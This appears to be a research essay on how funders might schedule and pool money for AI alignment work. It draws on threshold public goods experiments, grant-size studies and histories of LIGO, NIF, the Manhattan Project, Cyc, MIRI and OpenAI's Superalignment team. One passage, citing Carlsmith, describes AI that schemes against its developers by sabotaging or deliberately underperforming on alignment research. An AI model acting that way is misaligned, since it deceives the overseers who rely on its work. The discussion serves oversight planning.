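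Other forecasters allow for much longer timelines. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. Ord recommends preparing somewhat more for early AI than its probability alone would justify, while still funding work that takes years to pay off, such as starting a new research field. The November forecasts are a reason to shift further towards preparing for early AI. A doctoral programme that starts now, for example, would probably finish after the AI Futures Project's date.

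*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) used the earlier spending model to estimate how much worse a funder does by acting on a wrong forecast. Small changes in the funder's beliefs hardly affected the results. A funder stood to gain the most from a better forecast if the problem was hard and they were wrongly confident that AI would arrive soon. Even someone persuaded by the November forecasts should therefore probably save some money for later.

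The arrival of AI researchers is both a deadline for alignment work and a new supply of labour for it. The spending models describe the deadline well, but most leave out the added labour.

### What would make waiting pay

Cook and Corlouer allow for a burst of spending after a "fire alarm" that shows AGI is months away, but they assume that spending ten times as much at that point would produce only 12% more research. AI researchers could change this, because money spent on computing power could put thousands of them to work within days. Money saved until then might therefore buy far more research than it would now.

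But in their model, the prospect of an alarm makes it best to spend faster beforehand. This may be partly because they expect last-minute research to build on earlier research, so that doubling the stock of earlier research yields 23% more new work in the final months.

In the main scenario of Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, capability research speeds up tenfold over 18 months and safety research doesn't speed up at all. With everything else unchanged, safety research would have to become more than about three times as productive over that period before it could make sense to shift its compute towards the end, relative to the compute customers get. If AI accelerated both kinds of research equally, the case for spending early would be much weaker.

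An outside funder might also struggle to buy the labour. Gan notes that Anthropic has said it gets most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well in advance. A charity that tries to buy compute in the last six months may find little available, and may have no access to the best models. Anyone planning to wait should probably arrange compute and model access now.

### The time it takes to check

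METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks, and that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. Many alignment experiments consist largely of that kind of work. According to Wiblin's summary of a July 2026 interview with Ord, Ord believed that much depends on whether research mostly needs many small improvements or rare creative ideas. Ord thought at the time that AI had not yet shown it could produce such creative ideas.

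Even if AI had excellent ideas, people would still have to decide which results to trust. Suppose checking takes up 20% of the time in an ordinary research project, and AI does the other 80% a hundred times faster. One year of research with AI then achieves as much as 4.8 years without it. Doubling the AI's speed would raise that only to 4.9 years.

Now suppose people have two years before such AI arrives, and one year with it before the deadline.

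| Use of the first two years | Research completed by the deadline, in years of ordinary human work |
|---|---|
| Wait | 4.8 |
| Ordinary research | 6.8 |
| Methods that halve the time spent on checking | 9.3 |

If the problem takes 4 years of ordinary work, waiting is fine. If it takes 6, either kind of early work is enough, and if it takes 8, only early work on better checking methods is. But if AI results needed no human checking, one year with AI would equal a hundred ordinary years, and early research would hardly matter.

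Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, distinguishes experimental work from conceptual work, such as reasoning about how a system will behave in situations that nobody can safely test. People can evaluate experiments much as they do in other sciences. Conceptual arguments are harder to check, and experts often disagree about them. Carlsmith also considers AI that schemes against its developers. Such an AI could sabotage the research or deliberately do it badly, so reviewers would have to catch deception as well as honest mistakes.

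Gan's two papers are a small example of how a researcher and an AI can divide the work. Anthropic's Claude derived and checked algebra, wrote simulation code and edited the drafts under Gan's direction, and Gan checked all the output. One economist can manage that for two papers, but it would be much harder for a few hundred alignment researchers facing thousands of AI-written papers a week.

This affects the three agendas differently. Nobody has to trust an AI that writes proofs for formal verification, because a computer checks them. A funder could therefore leave much of the proof-writing to AI and pay people to work on specifications now.

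Checking the AI researchers may require interpretability and evals. If so, those tools have to be good enough before anyone relies on the AI's alignment research, and that could be well before the most dangerous systems exist. Waiting for AI to build them would mean trusting its work before it can be tested. More exploratory interpretability, such as cataloguing what thousands of parts of a network do, is easier to postpone.

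Funders could measure some of this directly. They could give current AI systems an alignment project that people have finished but not published, and record how long the AI takes to reproduce it and how long reviewers take to find any errors. If the AI finishes in a day and reviewers need a month, money would do more good spent on faster checking than on a head start.

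## Laboratory games and grant data on concentrating funds

Most of the calculations so far are for a single funder who controls the whole budget. In practice several funders decide separately, and an agenda that costs more than any one of them will pay depends on each trusting the others to contribute. Economists have studied this problem in the laboratory since the late 1970s, usually with students and small sums. Other researchers have used grant records to study whether large grants produce more science than small ones.

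### A game with a threshold

In a threshold public goods game, each player receives some money and decides how much to give to a shared project. If the total reaches a set threshold, everybody benefits, including players who gave nothing. Feige (2016), in *Voting and Equilibrium Selection in Threshold Public Goods Games*, gives the example of friends who pool their money for a party that none of them could afford alone.

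Suppose five players have €10 each, and a project costs €20 and is worth €8 to each player. Alberti and Cartwright (2010), in *Does the Endowment of Contributors Make a Difference in Threshold Public Games?*, describe two kinds of equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own contribution. In one kind, the contributions add up to exactly €20 and everyone pays less than €8. Anyone who gave less would lose the project, and anyone who gave more would waste the extra. In the other kind, such as when nobody gives anything, the total is so far below €20 that no single player would gain by making up the difference.

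If each player gives €4, they all finish with €14. If four players give €5 each and the fifth gives nothing, the fifth finishes with €18 and the others with €13. This is also an equilibrium. All five want the project to succeed, but each would like to be the one who doesn't pay. Alberti and Cartwright put the typical success rate in such experiments at 40% to 60%.

Croson and Marks pooled the early experiments in a meta-analysis in 2000. They were particularly interested in the step return, the project's total value to the group divided by its cost. In the example it is 5 × €8 ÷ €20, or 2. According to Feige's summary of the results, groups succeeded more often when the step return was higher and when players got their money back after a failure. They succeeded less often when there were more players or when each player had to give everything or nothing. Face-to-face discussion also helped,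 though only two treatments, both from one 1983 study, allowed it. Croson and Marks's own test of the step return was small, with three treatments of four groups each, but seven of the eight studies Feige lists on it found the same effect.

Suppose four of the five players give €4 each and the fifth gives nothing, so the total of €16 falls short of the threshold. Without refunds the four contributors finish with €6 each, and with refunds they finish with €10. A refund removes the risk of giving, but a player can still hope that the others will cover the cost. Feige lists six studies that varied the refund, and all six found that refunds raised the success rate, though two found this only tentatively. One of those two, *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions* (Cadsby and Maynes, 1999), also found that groups reached the threshold more easily when players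 could give any amount.

Alberti and Cartwright had 120 students play in groups of five for 25 rounds, with refunds. Groups did relatively well when the project needed either most of everyone's money or only a little. They did worst in between, when the cost was large enough to be worth avoiding but no single player was indispensable. Three funders might therefore find it easier to agree on an agenda that needs all three of them than on one that any two could pay for.

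Funders can copy the refund by making pledges that lapse if the total falls short of a fundraising target. These pledges don't protect them if the research misses its threshold, because by then the researchers have spent the money.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

In 2008, Milinski and colleagues introduced a version of the game in which players pay to avoid a loss, as countries might pay to avoid dangerous climate change. Six players each started with €40 and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group collected less than €120, the players risked losing whatever they had left. Half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one in ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%.

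Those last two results aren't really failures, because groups clearly lost by not cooperating only when the chance of loss was 90%. A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €36 when the chance of loss is 10%, €20 when it is 50% and €4 when it is 90%.

*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) adapted this game for 300 students. A group that missed its threshold always lost 90% of its remaining money, and players could propose a total for the group to aim at. All ten groups that knew the threshold was €120 reached it, seven of them exactly.

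Another 40 groups knew that the threshold was between €0 and €240, but not its exact value. Twenty of them knew the odds of each possible value, and four of these collected at least €120. The other 20 didn't know the odds, and only one of them reached €120. In one version, a student in another room had set the odds without knowing what they were for. A lower total was sometimes sensible, since €100 was the best target when every value was equally likely. But only one of the 40 groups collected as much as its members had proposed at the start.

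A funder trying to guess how much work an alignment agenda needs is in much the same position as the groups that didn't know the odds. Contributions varied widely among those groups. In the version with the student in another room, the least generous group gave €6 in the first round and €26 in all, while the most generous gave €14 and €118. With less uncertainty, a slow start mattered little. Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that early and equal contributions help groups cope with uncertainty. But the evidence is correlational, and a group of generous people would give more both in the first round and overall anyway.

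### Why an unknown threshold weakens cooperation

An uncertain threshold smooths expected returns, which helps a single funder who is deciding how much to spend but can ruin cooperation when players decide separately. The payoffs in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), an experiment with 400 students, show why. The students played in groups of ten, and each could contribute up to 20 poker chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each of the ten players €0.05, and each player lost €15 if the group fell short of the threshold.

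If the threshold is known to be 150 chips and the other nine players give 15 each, the tenth can prevent a personal loss of €15 by giving 15 chips, which cost €6. Selfish players will pay if they trust the others to do so. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, each expensive chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the fixed €0.05 added, a chip that costs €1 returns €2 to the group but only €0.20 to the player who buys it. A selfish player therefore wouldn't buy any chips at that price, although a planner who controlled all ten accounts would buy every one.

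The students behaved much as this predicts. When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided the catastrophe, including all ten groups that didn't know how large the loss would be. When the threshold was unknown, 16 of 20 groups gave too little to have any chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the other four still faced at least an 80% chance of it. Groups with an unknown threshold contributed fewer than 80 chips on average, about half as many as groups with a known one. Players with an unknown threshold had proposed higher totals and pledged slightly more, but most gave less than they had pledged.

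The same payoffs also determine how much uncertainty the players can tolerate. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of R chips, buying an expensive chip reduces the buyer's expected loss by €15 ÷ R. The chip costs €0.95 after the fixed return, so it is worth buying only if R is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges above and below that value.

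| Threshold, in chips | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. No group in the third or fourth row had any chance. (The first and last rows match results from the 2012 experiment and probably come from the same groups, so they aren't a second confirmation.)

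These failures don't mean that funders should keep quiet about possible thresholds. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. The paper also describes the breakdown of cooperation under uncertainty as a consistent finding across several experiments.

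### A few large donors who can talk

The 16-chip dividing line depends on the stakes. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, players would have reason to cooperate across a range of up to 158 chips. This matters for alignment, where the threshold may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. A donor who sees an AI catastrophe as vastly worse than the loss of a grant could tolerate far more uncertainty than the students did.

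Motives matter even more. The students were playing for their own money, so each counted only €0.20 of the €2 that an expensive chip was worth. A foundation that wants to prevent a catastrophe for everybody's sake should count the full €2. Two foundations with the same goal and the same beliefs would behave like a single planner, however uncertain the threshold was. But real foundations have other causes to support and disagree about which agenda is most promising, so each may prefer that somebody else pay for the shared project. The laboratory results are more relevant in that case.

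Having only a few donors probably helps, since smaller groups succeed more often. Talking helps less reliably. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, pledges worked well only when players had a reason to keep them. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that when players could tell each other how they felt about the group's prospects, outcomes improved overall but committed free riders didn't change their behaviour.

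Large donors, unlike the students, can sign a contract. A binding agreement to give 20 chips each would leave every player in the 100-to-200 game €14 better off than if nobody gave. Funders could similarly each promise $10 million on condition that the others do the same. They can also pay in stages and stop if a partner doesn't keep its promise, although stopping halfway may waste what they have already spent.

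Players in these games didn't have to choose between projects. Alignment funders would have to agree on an agenda before they could share its cost, and a contract about money won't settle a disagreement about which research works. Students who reached the threshold also knew that they would get the benefit, whereas funders might pay for an entire programme and still not know whether it had succeeded.

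### Whether larger grants produce more science

Cooperation is worthwhile only if a large sum achieves more in one place than in several. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, looked for this advantage among 374 Canadian researchers who received grants from the country's natural sciences council in 2002. They fitted the formula I = a × F^b, where F is a researcher's funding over four years and I is a measure of scientific impact. If b is above 1, doubling a grant more than doubles its impact, so one large grant achieves more than several small ones with the same total, and if b is below 1 it achieves less.

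Their estimates of b imply the following gains for a researcher with twice as much funding.

| Measure | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers published | 32% | 79% | 31% |
| Citations to those papers | 69% | 120% | 66% |
| Citations to the best-cited paper | 48% | 73% | 49% |

Only citations in chemistry rose more than in proportion to funding, and that estimate of b wasn't significantly different from 1. Funding never explained more than 28% of the variation between researchers. There were hints of a minimum useful grant of about $16,000 to $25,000 a year, but too few researchers had grants that small for Fortin and Currie to be sure.

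Fortin and Currie also tested whether larger grants produce more outstanding work, by comparing one researcher with a double-sized grant to two researchers with ordinary grants. The best paper from the well-funded researcher received 14% fewer citations on average than the best paper from the pair, and the pair produced 20% more highly cited papers. Individual results varied so much that funding a second researcher did more to produce high-impact work than doubling the first researcher's grant.

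Committees tend to give more money to people who already look productive, which would make large grants seem more effective than they are. Some research is expensive, which would make large grants seem less effective than they are, though Fortin and Currie thought this effect was minor for these grants. They also found that researchers whose grants grew in the next four years didn't publish more as a result.

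A 2020 review by Aagaard and colleagues, covering 92 papers on whether to concentrate or disperse research funding, found that most of the arguments favoured dispersal and that many studies showed flat or diminishing returns to grant size. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, a 2016 study of Centres of Excellence, summarises earlier research that found a critical mass of about five to eight people per group and no conclusive evidence that larger groups are more efficient. This critical mass is a kind of threshold, but a funder could pay for many teams of that size for less than the cost of an entire agenda.

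The case for concentrating funds relies partly on shared equipment and partly on differences between scientists. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) points out that nobody can build a telescope or a particle accelerator with small separate grants. It also notes that a few scientists produce a large share of important work and that past performance predicts future performance. Fortin and Currie also found that past performance predicts future performance, but the productive researchers in their data stayed productive whether or not their funding changed. This is a reason to make sure these researchers have a grant, though not necessarily a large one.

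### Patience with failure

A grant's length and the consequences of failure may matter as much as its size. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. Grants from the government's National Institutes of Health (NIH) come with short review cycles and promised results, and scientists who fail have trouble renewing them.

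The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI began supporting between 1993 and 1995, and tracked their work through 2006, according to an article reposted by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009). Because HHMI chooses people who are already very successful, Azoulay and colleagues weighted a group of similarly accomplished NIH scientists to resemble the HHMI group, and compared how each group's output changed over time. The HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and were more likely to move into new lines of research.

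This is the most encouraging result here for a funder of threshold research, which may have no results at its first few reviews. A funder who demands steady results would cancel such research even if it was going to succeed. But the comparison can't show that patience alone caused the difference, because HHMI support differs from an NIH grant in several ways. Weighting also can't remove every difference between the two groups, since HHMI's selectors may have recognised promise that doesn't appear in a publication record. And patience that helps proven scientists explore may do less for an average team, or for an agenda that isn't going to work.

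### Why average citations miss rare successes

Suppose one research programme in a thousand produces a breakthrough on a small grant, and one in five hundred does on a large grant. A sample of 374 researchers, as in Fortin and Currie's study, would have a 69% chance of containing no breakthroughs if all the grants were small and a 47% chance if they were all large. The study could therefore measure ordinary output quite well and still provide almost no evidence about which policy leads to more breakthroughs.

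Fortin and Currie also reduced the weight of extreme successes by taking logarithms of their data, as researchers commonly do when a few values are enormous. On that scale, going from 100 citations to 10,000 counts the same as going from 1 to 100. Their comparison of most-cited papers is more informative, but highly cited papers are still far more common than discoveries that change a field.

Citations also don't measure safety. Scientists may cite an interpretability paper hundreds of times for its useful method, even if nobody can yet use that method to make an AI system safer. Citations could rise smoothly while risk barely fell, so diminishing returns in citations are compatible with a threshold in safety.

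Fortin and Currie treat each grantee as an experiment and argue that more experiments give a better chance of a great discovery. This is a good argument when a small grant buys a real chance of success, but not when the decisive experiment costs more than any small grant can cover.

Alignment research includes both kinds of work. A theorist looking for a better way to specify what an AI system must not do may need little more than a salary, so funding many such people makes sense. Testing whether an interpretability tool works on the largest models may require more computing power than a small grant can pay for.

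## Past research programmes that staked much on one result

Statistics on ordinary grants are of little use for understanding rare and expensive breakthroughs, so this section covers programmes that aimed for one. The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed paid for several approaches at once because time was short. LIGO and the National Ignition Facility, two physics experiments, each ran for years before achieving the one result that justified building it. Cyc, OpenAI's Superalignment team and a research programme at MIRI all worked on AI, and none reached its goal.

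### Five routes to bomb material

A nuclear bomb has an unusually sharp threshold. A chain reaction dies out in anything less than a critical mass of uranium-235 or plutonium, so half the necessary material makes no bomb. In early 1942 the United States had almost none of either. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it using a tiny difference in weight. A single laboratory spectrometer would have taken 27,000 years to separate one gram, according to the Nuclear Museum.

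That May, Vannevar Bush, who led American wartime research, asked for recommendations on every approach regardless of cost. A committee compared gaseous diffusion, centrifuges, electromagnetic separation and nuclear reactors, which make plutonium. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the committee recommended pushing all four as fast as possible. The project later added a fifth method, thermal diffusion.

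The Manhattan Project had cost nearly $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. More than half of that went on two plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, one for gaseous diffusion and one for electromagnetic separation. In a map of the steps to the bomb, Ord (2022) lists two steps for each way of separating uranium, first finding a technique and then carrying it out. Carrying out the techniques cost far more than finding them.

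In theory, parallel research is most attractive when a cheap first stage shows which approach to continue. The project's managers did some of this. In late 1942 they narrowed the uranium plants to two methods and dropped the centrifuge, which had worked as far as anyone had taken it. (It later became the standard way to enrich uranium, so losing a race against a deadline says little about a method's long-run promise.) But mostly they couldn't wait for the first stage. Work on the huge plutonium complex at Hanford began only six months after builders broke ground on the pilot plant, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*

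All the production methods that the Manhattan Project's planners kept yielded material. In 1945 the two diffusion methods couldn't yet enrich uranium enough for a weapon, so engineers sent the partly enriched uranium to the electromagnetic plant for further enrichment. The planners had funded these methods as substitutes but ended up using them as stages of one process. A method that could only partly enrich uranium was still useful because another could enrich its output further.

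The war determined only loosely when the Manhattan Project would stop. The project began out of fear of a German bomb, but work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan that August. After the war, the government largely gave up electromagnetic separation for weapons because it cost so much, though the technique later proved useful in nuclear medicine.

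### Six vaccines at once

Operation Warp Speed was the US government's attempt to get COVID-19 vaccines in months instead of years. In mid-2020 the Food and Drug Administration set the threshold by announcing that it would expect a vaccine to prevent at least half of cases. A vaccine that prevented 40% might still have saved many lives, so the jump in payoff at 50% came more from the FDA's rule than from the medical benefit.

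The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted six vaccine candidates, two for each of three mechanisms for making the body produce antibodies. The programme could therefore survive the failure of a whole mechanism or of a single company.

The government had spent almost $10 billion on the six vaccine candidates by October 2020, according to the encyclopedia article *Operation Warp Speed*. Moderna's share was about $2.5 billion. Officials announced most of that in August, three months before anyone knew whether Moderna's vaccine worked. Much of the money would have been wasted if the trial had failed. GAO found that developers also ran some trial phases at the same time as each other or as animal studies.

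By the end of January 2021, two vaccines had emergency authorisation and five of the six candidates had entered the final phase of trials, according to GAO. A third vaccine had authorisation by August. Another was delayed because it produced too weak an immune response in older people.

Fewer candidates would have been enough in hindsight, but nobody knew in early 2020 which ones to leave out. A funder who backed only proven methods would have missed the first two successes, which used messenger RNA, the newest of the three mechanisms and one that had never produced an authorised vaccine.

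However, scientists had been developing these mechanisms for decades before the pandemic. The $10 billion paid for the last stage of the work, so the programme's speed is poor evidence of how quickly funding can get a field to a distant threshold.

### LIGO's years without a detection

Gravitational waves are ripples in space that slightly stretch and squeeze distances as they pass. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) searches for them by comparing the lengths of two 4-kilometre arms. Congress first funded LIGO in 1991, and it detected no gravitational waves until 2015.

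The search for gravitational waves began with Joseph Weber, a physicist who apparently never asked how sensitive a detector had to be. In the 1960s he built metal cylinders that would ring when a wave passed. Saulson (2019) writes in *"Sufficiently Advanced Technology" for Gravitational Wave Detection* that the first ones cost only a few tens of thousands of dollars. Weber soon reported detections, at least a thousand times more often than astrophysicists could explain. A 1972 review by two theorists still called the evidence "fairly convincing". Between 1972 and 1974 other groups built their own detectors and found nothing like Weber's results.

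Physicists then split into two groups. One wanted to cool Weber's cylinders to cut their noise, which was fairly cheap and used equipment they understood. To detect anything, these cylinders would probably need a supernova in our own galaxy, which happens once or a few times a century, and its waves would have to be as strong as anyone thought possible. The other group wanted to build laser interferometers several kilometres long, which were far more complex and expensive. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded both for decades, and Saulson stresses that the right choice was far from clear in 1974.

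In 1978 the physicist Paul Clark estimated how sensitive a gravitational-wave detector would need to be. Pairs of neutron stars spiral together and collide, and theorists can calculate the strength of the resulting waves from general relativity. Astronomers also had a reasonable idea of how common such pairs are. For a detector to record one collision a year, it would probably have to measure a change in length of one part in 10²², which for a 4-kilometre arm is thousands of times less than the width of a proton.

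The team now had a threshold in units that engineers could measure. According to a 1983 design study, interferometers could reach it for about $100 million. By 1989 the team had become more realistic, and the detector it asked NSF to build fell short of the threshold by about a factor of ten. The team acknowledged this in its proposal, writing that the first detector had "significant possibilities" of success and that an improved one would probably find waves if the first did not.

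Many scientists objected to LIGO. Gabriela González and David Reitze recall in the American Physical Society's *Matters of Gravity* (2016) that critics considered it too risky and too expensive for what astronomers would gain. NSF went ahead in two stages because the leap from small prototypes to an adequate detector was too large for one step.

Shoemaker (2010), in *Advanced LIGO*, puts the original detector's expected rate at one neutron-star collision every 50 years, give or take a factor of ten. A detector twice as sensitive can detect collisions twice as far away, so it covers eight times the volume of space. If collisions are evenly spread and happen at random times, the chance of detecting at least one in a year of observing is as follows.

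| Sensitivity compared with the first detector | Expected detections a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.02 | 2% |
| 2 times | 0.16 | 15% |
| 3 times | 0.54 | 42% |
| 4 times | 1.3 | 72% |
| 5 times | 2.5 | 92% |
| 10 times | 20 | Almost 100% |

Steady engineering progress therefore produces an S-shaped return. Doubling the original sensitivity adds 13 percentage points, going from three times to four times adds 30, and everything beyond five times adds only 8.

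LIGO's first detectors reached their intended sensitivity in 2005, much later than the team had expected, and found nothing in the next five years. By September 2015, their replacements were about four times as sensitive. On the 14th, four days before their first official run was due to begin, they detected the collision of two black holes. Black holes of that size are much heavier than neutron stars, so their collisions can be detected from much further away, but nobody had been able to predict how often they happen. LIGO succeeded before reaching the calculated threshold, which was the sensitivity at which a detection was nearly certain.

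LIGO's first detectors found no gravitational waves, but they led to over 100 papers, many of which set limits on how strong or common various kinds of waves could be. The team also reused the sites and the vacuum system for the second stage. According to LIGO's *NSF and the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory* (2022), NSF had spent about $1.4 billion in total by then, and scientists had detected some 90 signals. But the papers and reused facilities wouldn't have justified that sum if LIGO had never detected a wave.

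The team had to collect a full year of data at the intended sensitivity before starting the upgrade, but NSF did not make funding for the upgrade depend on a detection. NSF would count the upgrade as complete once the new detectors could hold their mirrors in working position for two hours. Both requirements were within the builders' control. If NSF had instead required a detection by 2010, it would have cancelled a project that was on course.

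### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 lasers into a gold cylinder the size of a pencil eraser. The resulting X-rays crush a capsule of hydrogen fuel until some of the atoms fuse. Fusion releases helium nuclei, which heat the surrounding fuel and make more of it fuse. Once this process heats the fuel faster than the fuel loses energy, fusion accelerates, and a slightly better implosion releases far more energy.

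GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010) reports that the programme defined ignition as producing at least as much fusion energy as the laser energy used. Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility likely to miss target success date again* (2012) reports that construction was originally planned to finish in 2002 for $1.1 billion, but took until 2009 and cost $3.5 billion. A separate campaign to achieve ignition cost over $2 billion more.

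The National Ignition Campaign had a deadline of 30 September 2012 to achieve fusion ignition. Expert advisers had warned in 2005 that ignition by 2010 was unlikely, and the Department of Energy's *Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (2012) asked each outside reviewer to estimate the chance of success by the end of that year. Funders rarely ask for such an estimate, though it would be useful for any research whose benefits come only past a threshold. When the deadline passed without ignition, the government ended the campaign and gave more laser time to other experiments.

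The schedule had relied on computer simulations. An official quoted in Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* admitted that NIF would already have ignited if the simulations had been accurate. By 2016 the question in a government review was whether NIF could ever ignite, rather than when, according to AIP's *National Ignition Facility May Never Ignite, DOE Admits* (2016). Stephen Bodner, a former head of the Naval Research Laboratory's rival laser programme, had predicted in 1995 that instabilities would prevent ignition, and now felt vindicated.

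Five years later the results changed abruptly. The first two rows below are estimates based on multiples reported by R&D World.

| Experiment | Fusion energy, in megajoules | Share of laser energy |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2018 | About 0.05 | About 3% |
| Spring 2021 | About 0.17 | About 9% |
| August 2021 | 1.37 | 72% |
| December 2022 | 3.1 | 150% |
| April 2025 | 8.6 | 413% |

The laser energy changed little over these years. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026) attributes the latest jump to a better-made target and improved laser delivery. In 2018, after nine years of operation, NIF had achieved 3% of its goal, and a funder judging it by that figure would probably have closed it.

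The date NIF succeeded depends on how success is defined. Its August 2021 experiment met several versions of the standard physical criterion for a self-sustaining burn, but fell short of the programme's energy goal, which NIF passed on 5 December 2022. Neither result brings fusion power close, since the lasers draw far more electrical energy than they deliver to the target. The 2016 review's ultimate aim for weapons research was 500 megajoules, about 58 times NIF's record.

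NIF survived a decade of failing to reach ignition largely because it also had a use in weapons research. The United States no longer tests nuclear weapons by exploding them, and scientists use NIF to check their models of how the weapons behave. Officials told GAO in 2010 that missing the 2012 deadline would not immediately harm this work, although some questions could be answered only with ignition. Scientific American reports that the experiments had already clarified how energy passes from a weapon's fission stage to its much more powerful fusion stage.

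How much this was worth is disputed. Bodner told AIP that conditions in NIF are so unlike those in a weapon that using the results would be "outrageously irresponsible". David Crandall, who had helped to oversee NIF for the government, disagreed, saying it had provided important data on plutonium at high pressure. He also thought weapons scientists had learned from the failed simulations to be more careful about extrapolating. Both men had a professional stake in the answer. Stephen Dean, who ran a fusion advocacy group, thought officials had shifted the emphasis to weapons to avoid being held accountable for achieving ignition.

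Congress was paying about $450 million a year to run NIF in 2012. At that rate, the decade between the missed deadline and ignition cost about $4.5 billion. Congress may have kept funding NIF because the weapons research was worth the money, or because closing a $3.5 billion laser was politically difficult. Ignition has since begun to serve the weapons programme directly. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) reports the first high-yield experiment for modernising the stockpile. It also reports damage to the optics that has temporarily limited the laser's energy.

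### Cyc

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas. He thought AI programs were brittle because they lacked the common sense that people never bother to write down, such as the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. Cyc's staff would write this knowledge in formal logic, one statement at a time. Once Cyc had enough of these statements, it was supposed to read ordinary text and learn the rest largely by itself, with people acting as tutors. Lenat at first expected this to take about a decade.

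It hadn't happened when Lenat died in 2023. By then the project had taken well over a thousand person-years and produced tens of millions of statements. Language models had meanwhile learned a great deal of common sense from ordinary text, without anyone writing it out in logic.

Cyc had some success short of its original goal. Government agencies and companies paid for applications that used its knowledge, and the income kept the project going. It also meant that Lenat was never forced to decide whether to keep pursuing the original goal. He had no agreed date or result at which to stop, and could always argue that Cyc needed more knowledge.

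Cyc's staff could count the statements they had entered, but this didn't show how close they were to the threshold, because the count would have risen just as steadily if the theory was wrong. Another million statements would bring Cyc closer to learning by itself only if the theory was right and the threshold was within reach. LIGO's engineers, by contrast, could compare each drop in noise with the level needed to detect gravitational waves.

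### MIRI's research from 2017 to 2020

MIRI, where Soares and Yudkowsky work, began several new lines of research in 2017. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) describes the main aim as finding practical new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the training methods behind modern machine learning. Partly finished foundations would have been of little use to companies training ordinary neural networks, so the plan probably had a high threshold.

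At the end of 2019, MIRI thought it was making "steady progress" but was disappointed by the concrete results. A year later Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether MIRI had done the research badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong.

MIRI gave up partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed. Stopping on these grounds is sensible for a funder who can't tell where the threshold is, though it will also end some programmes that were about to succeed.

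The whole institute spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020, including other research and the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. It hadn't bet everything on the new directions. According to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), it continued its older theoretical work on agents. In 2020 it published new mathematical frameworks for describing agents and for reasoning about environments they can't fully model. After the failure, it considered hosting a more varied set of projects, among other options.

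MIRI kept most of the 2017 research private by default, so outsiders couldn't judge how close it had come or build on what was left. This reduced the value of any partial progress. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee giving a personal opinion called a failed research push "absolutely the right bet" but said it had led to essentially nothing. The employee dates this push to 2020 and 2021, so the comment may refer to the end of the same work or to a later attempt. Both judgements could be true, since a long shot can be worth taking and still fail, but we can't tell from one failure what the odds were.

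### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of solving the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on enormous amounts of computing power. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute it had already secured, to be used over the four years.

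Under the plan, researchers would use AI to help people judge tasks too difficult to judge alone, study how models extend what they learn to tasks nobody can supervise, and search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of it inside the models. They would also train misaligned models on purpose and check whether their methods detected these models. This last step could have measured progress well before the final goal.

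The final test was much vaguer. OpenAI said that solving the problem would include convincing experts in machine learning and safety with evidence and arguments. Experts disagree about what would count as enough evidence, and persuasive researchers might pass without having solved the problem.

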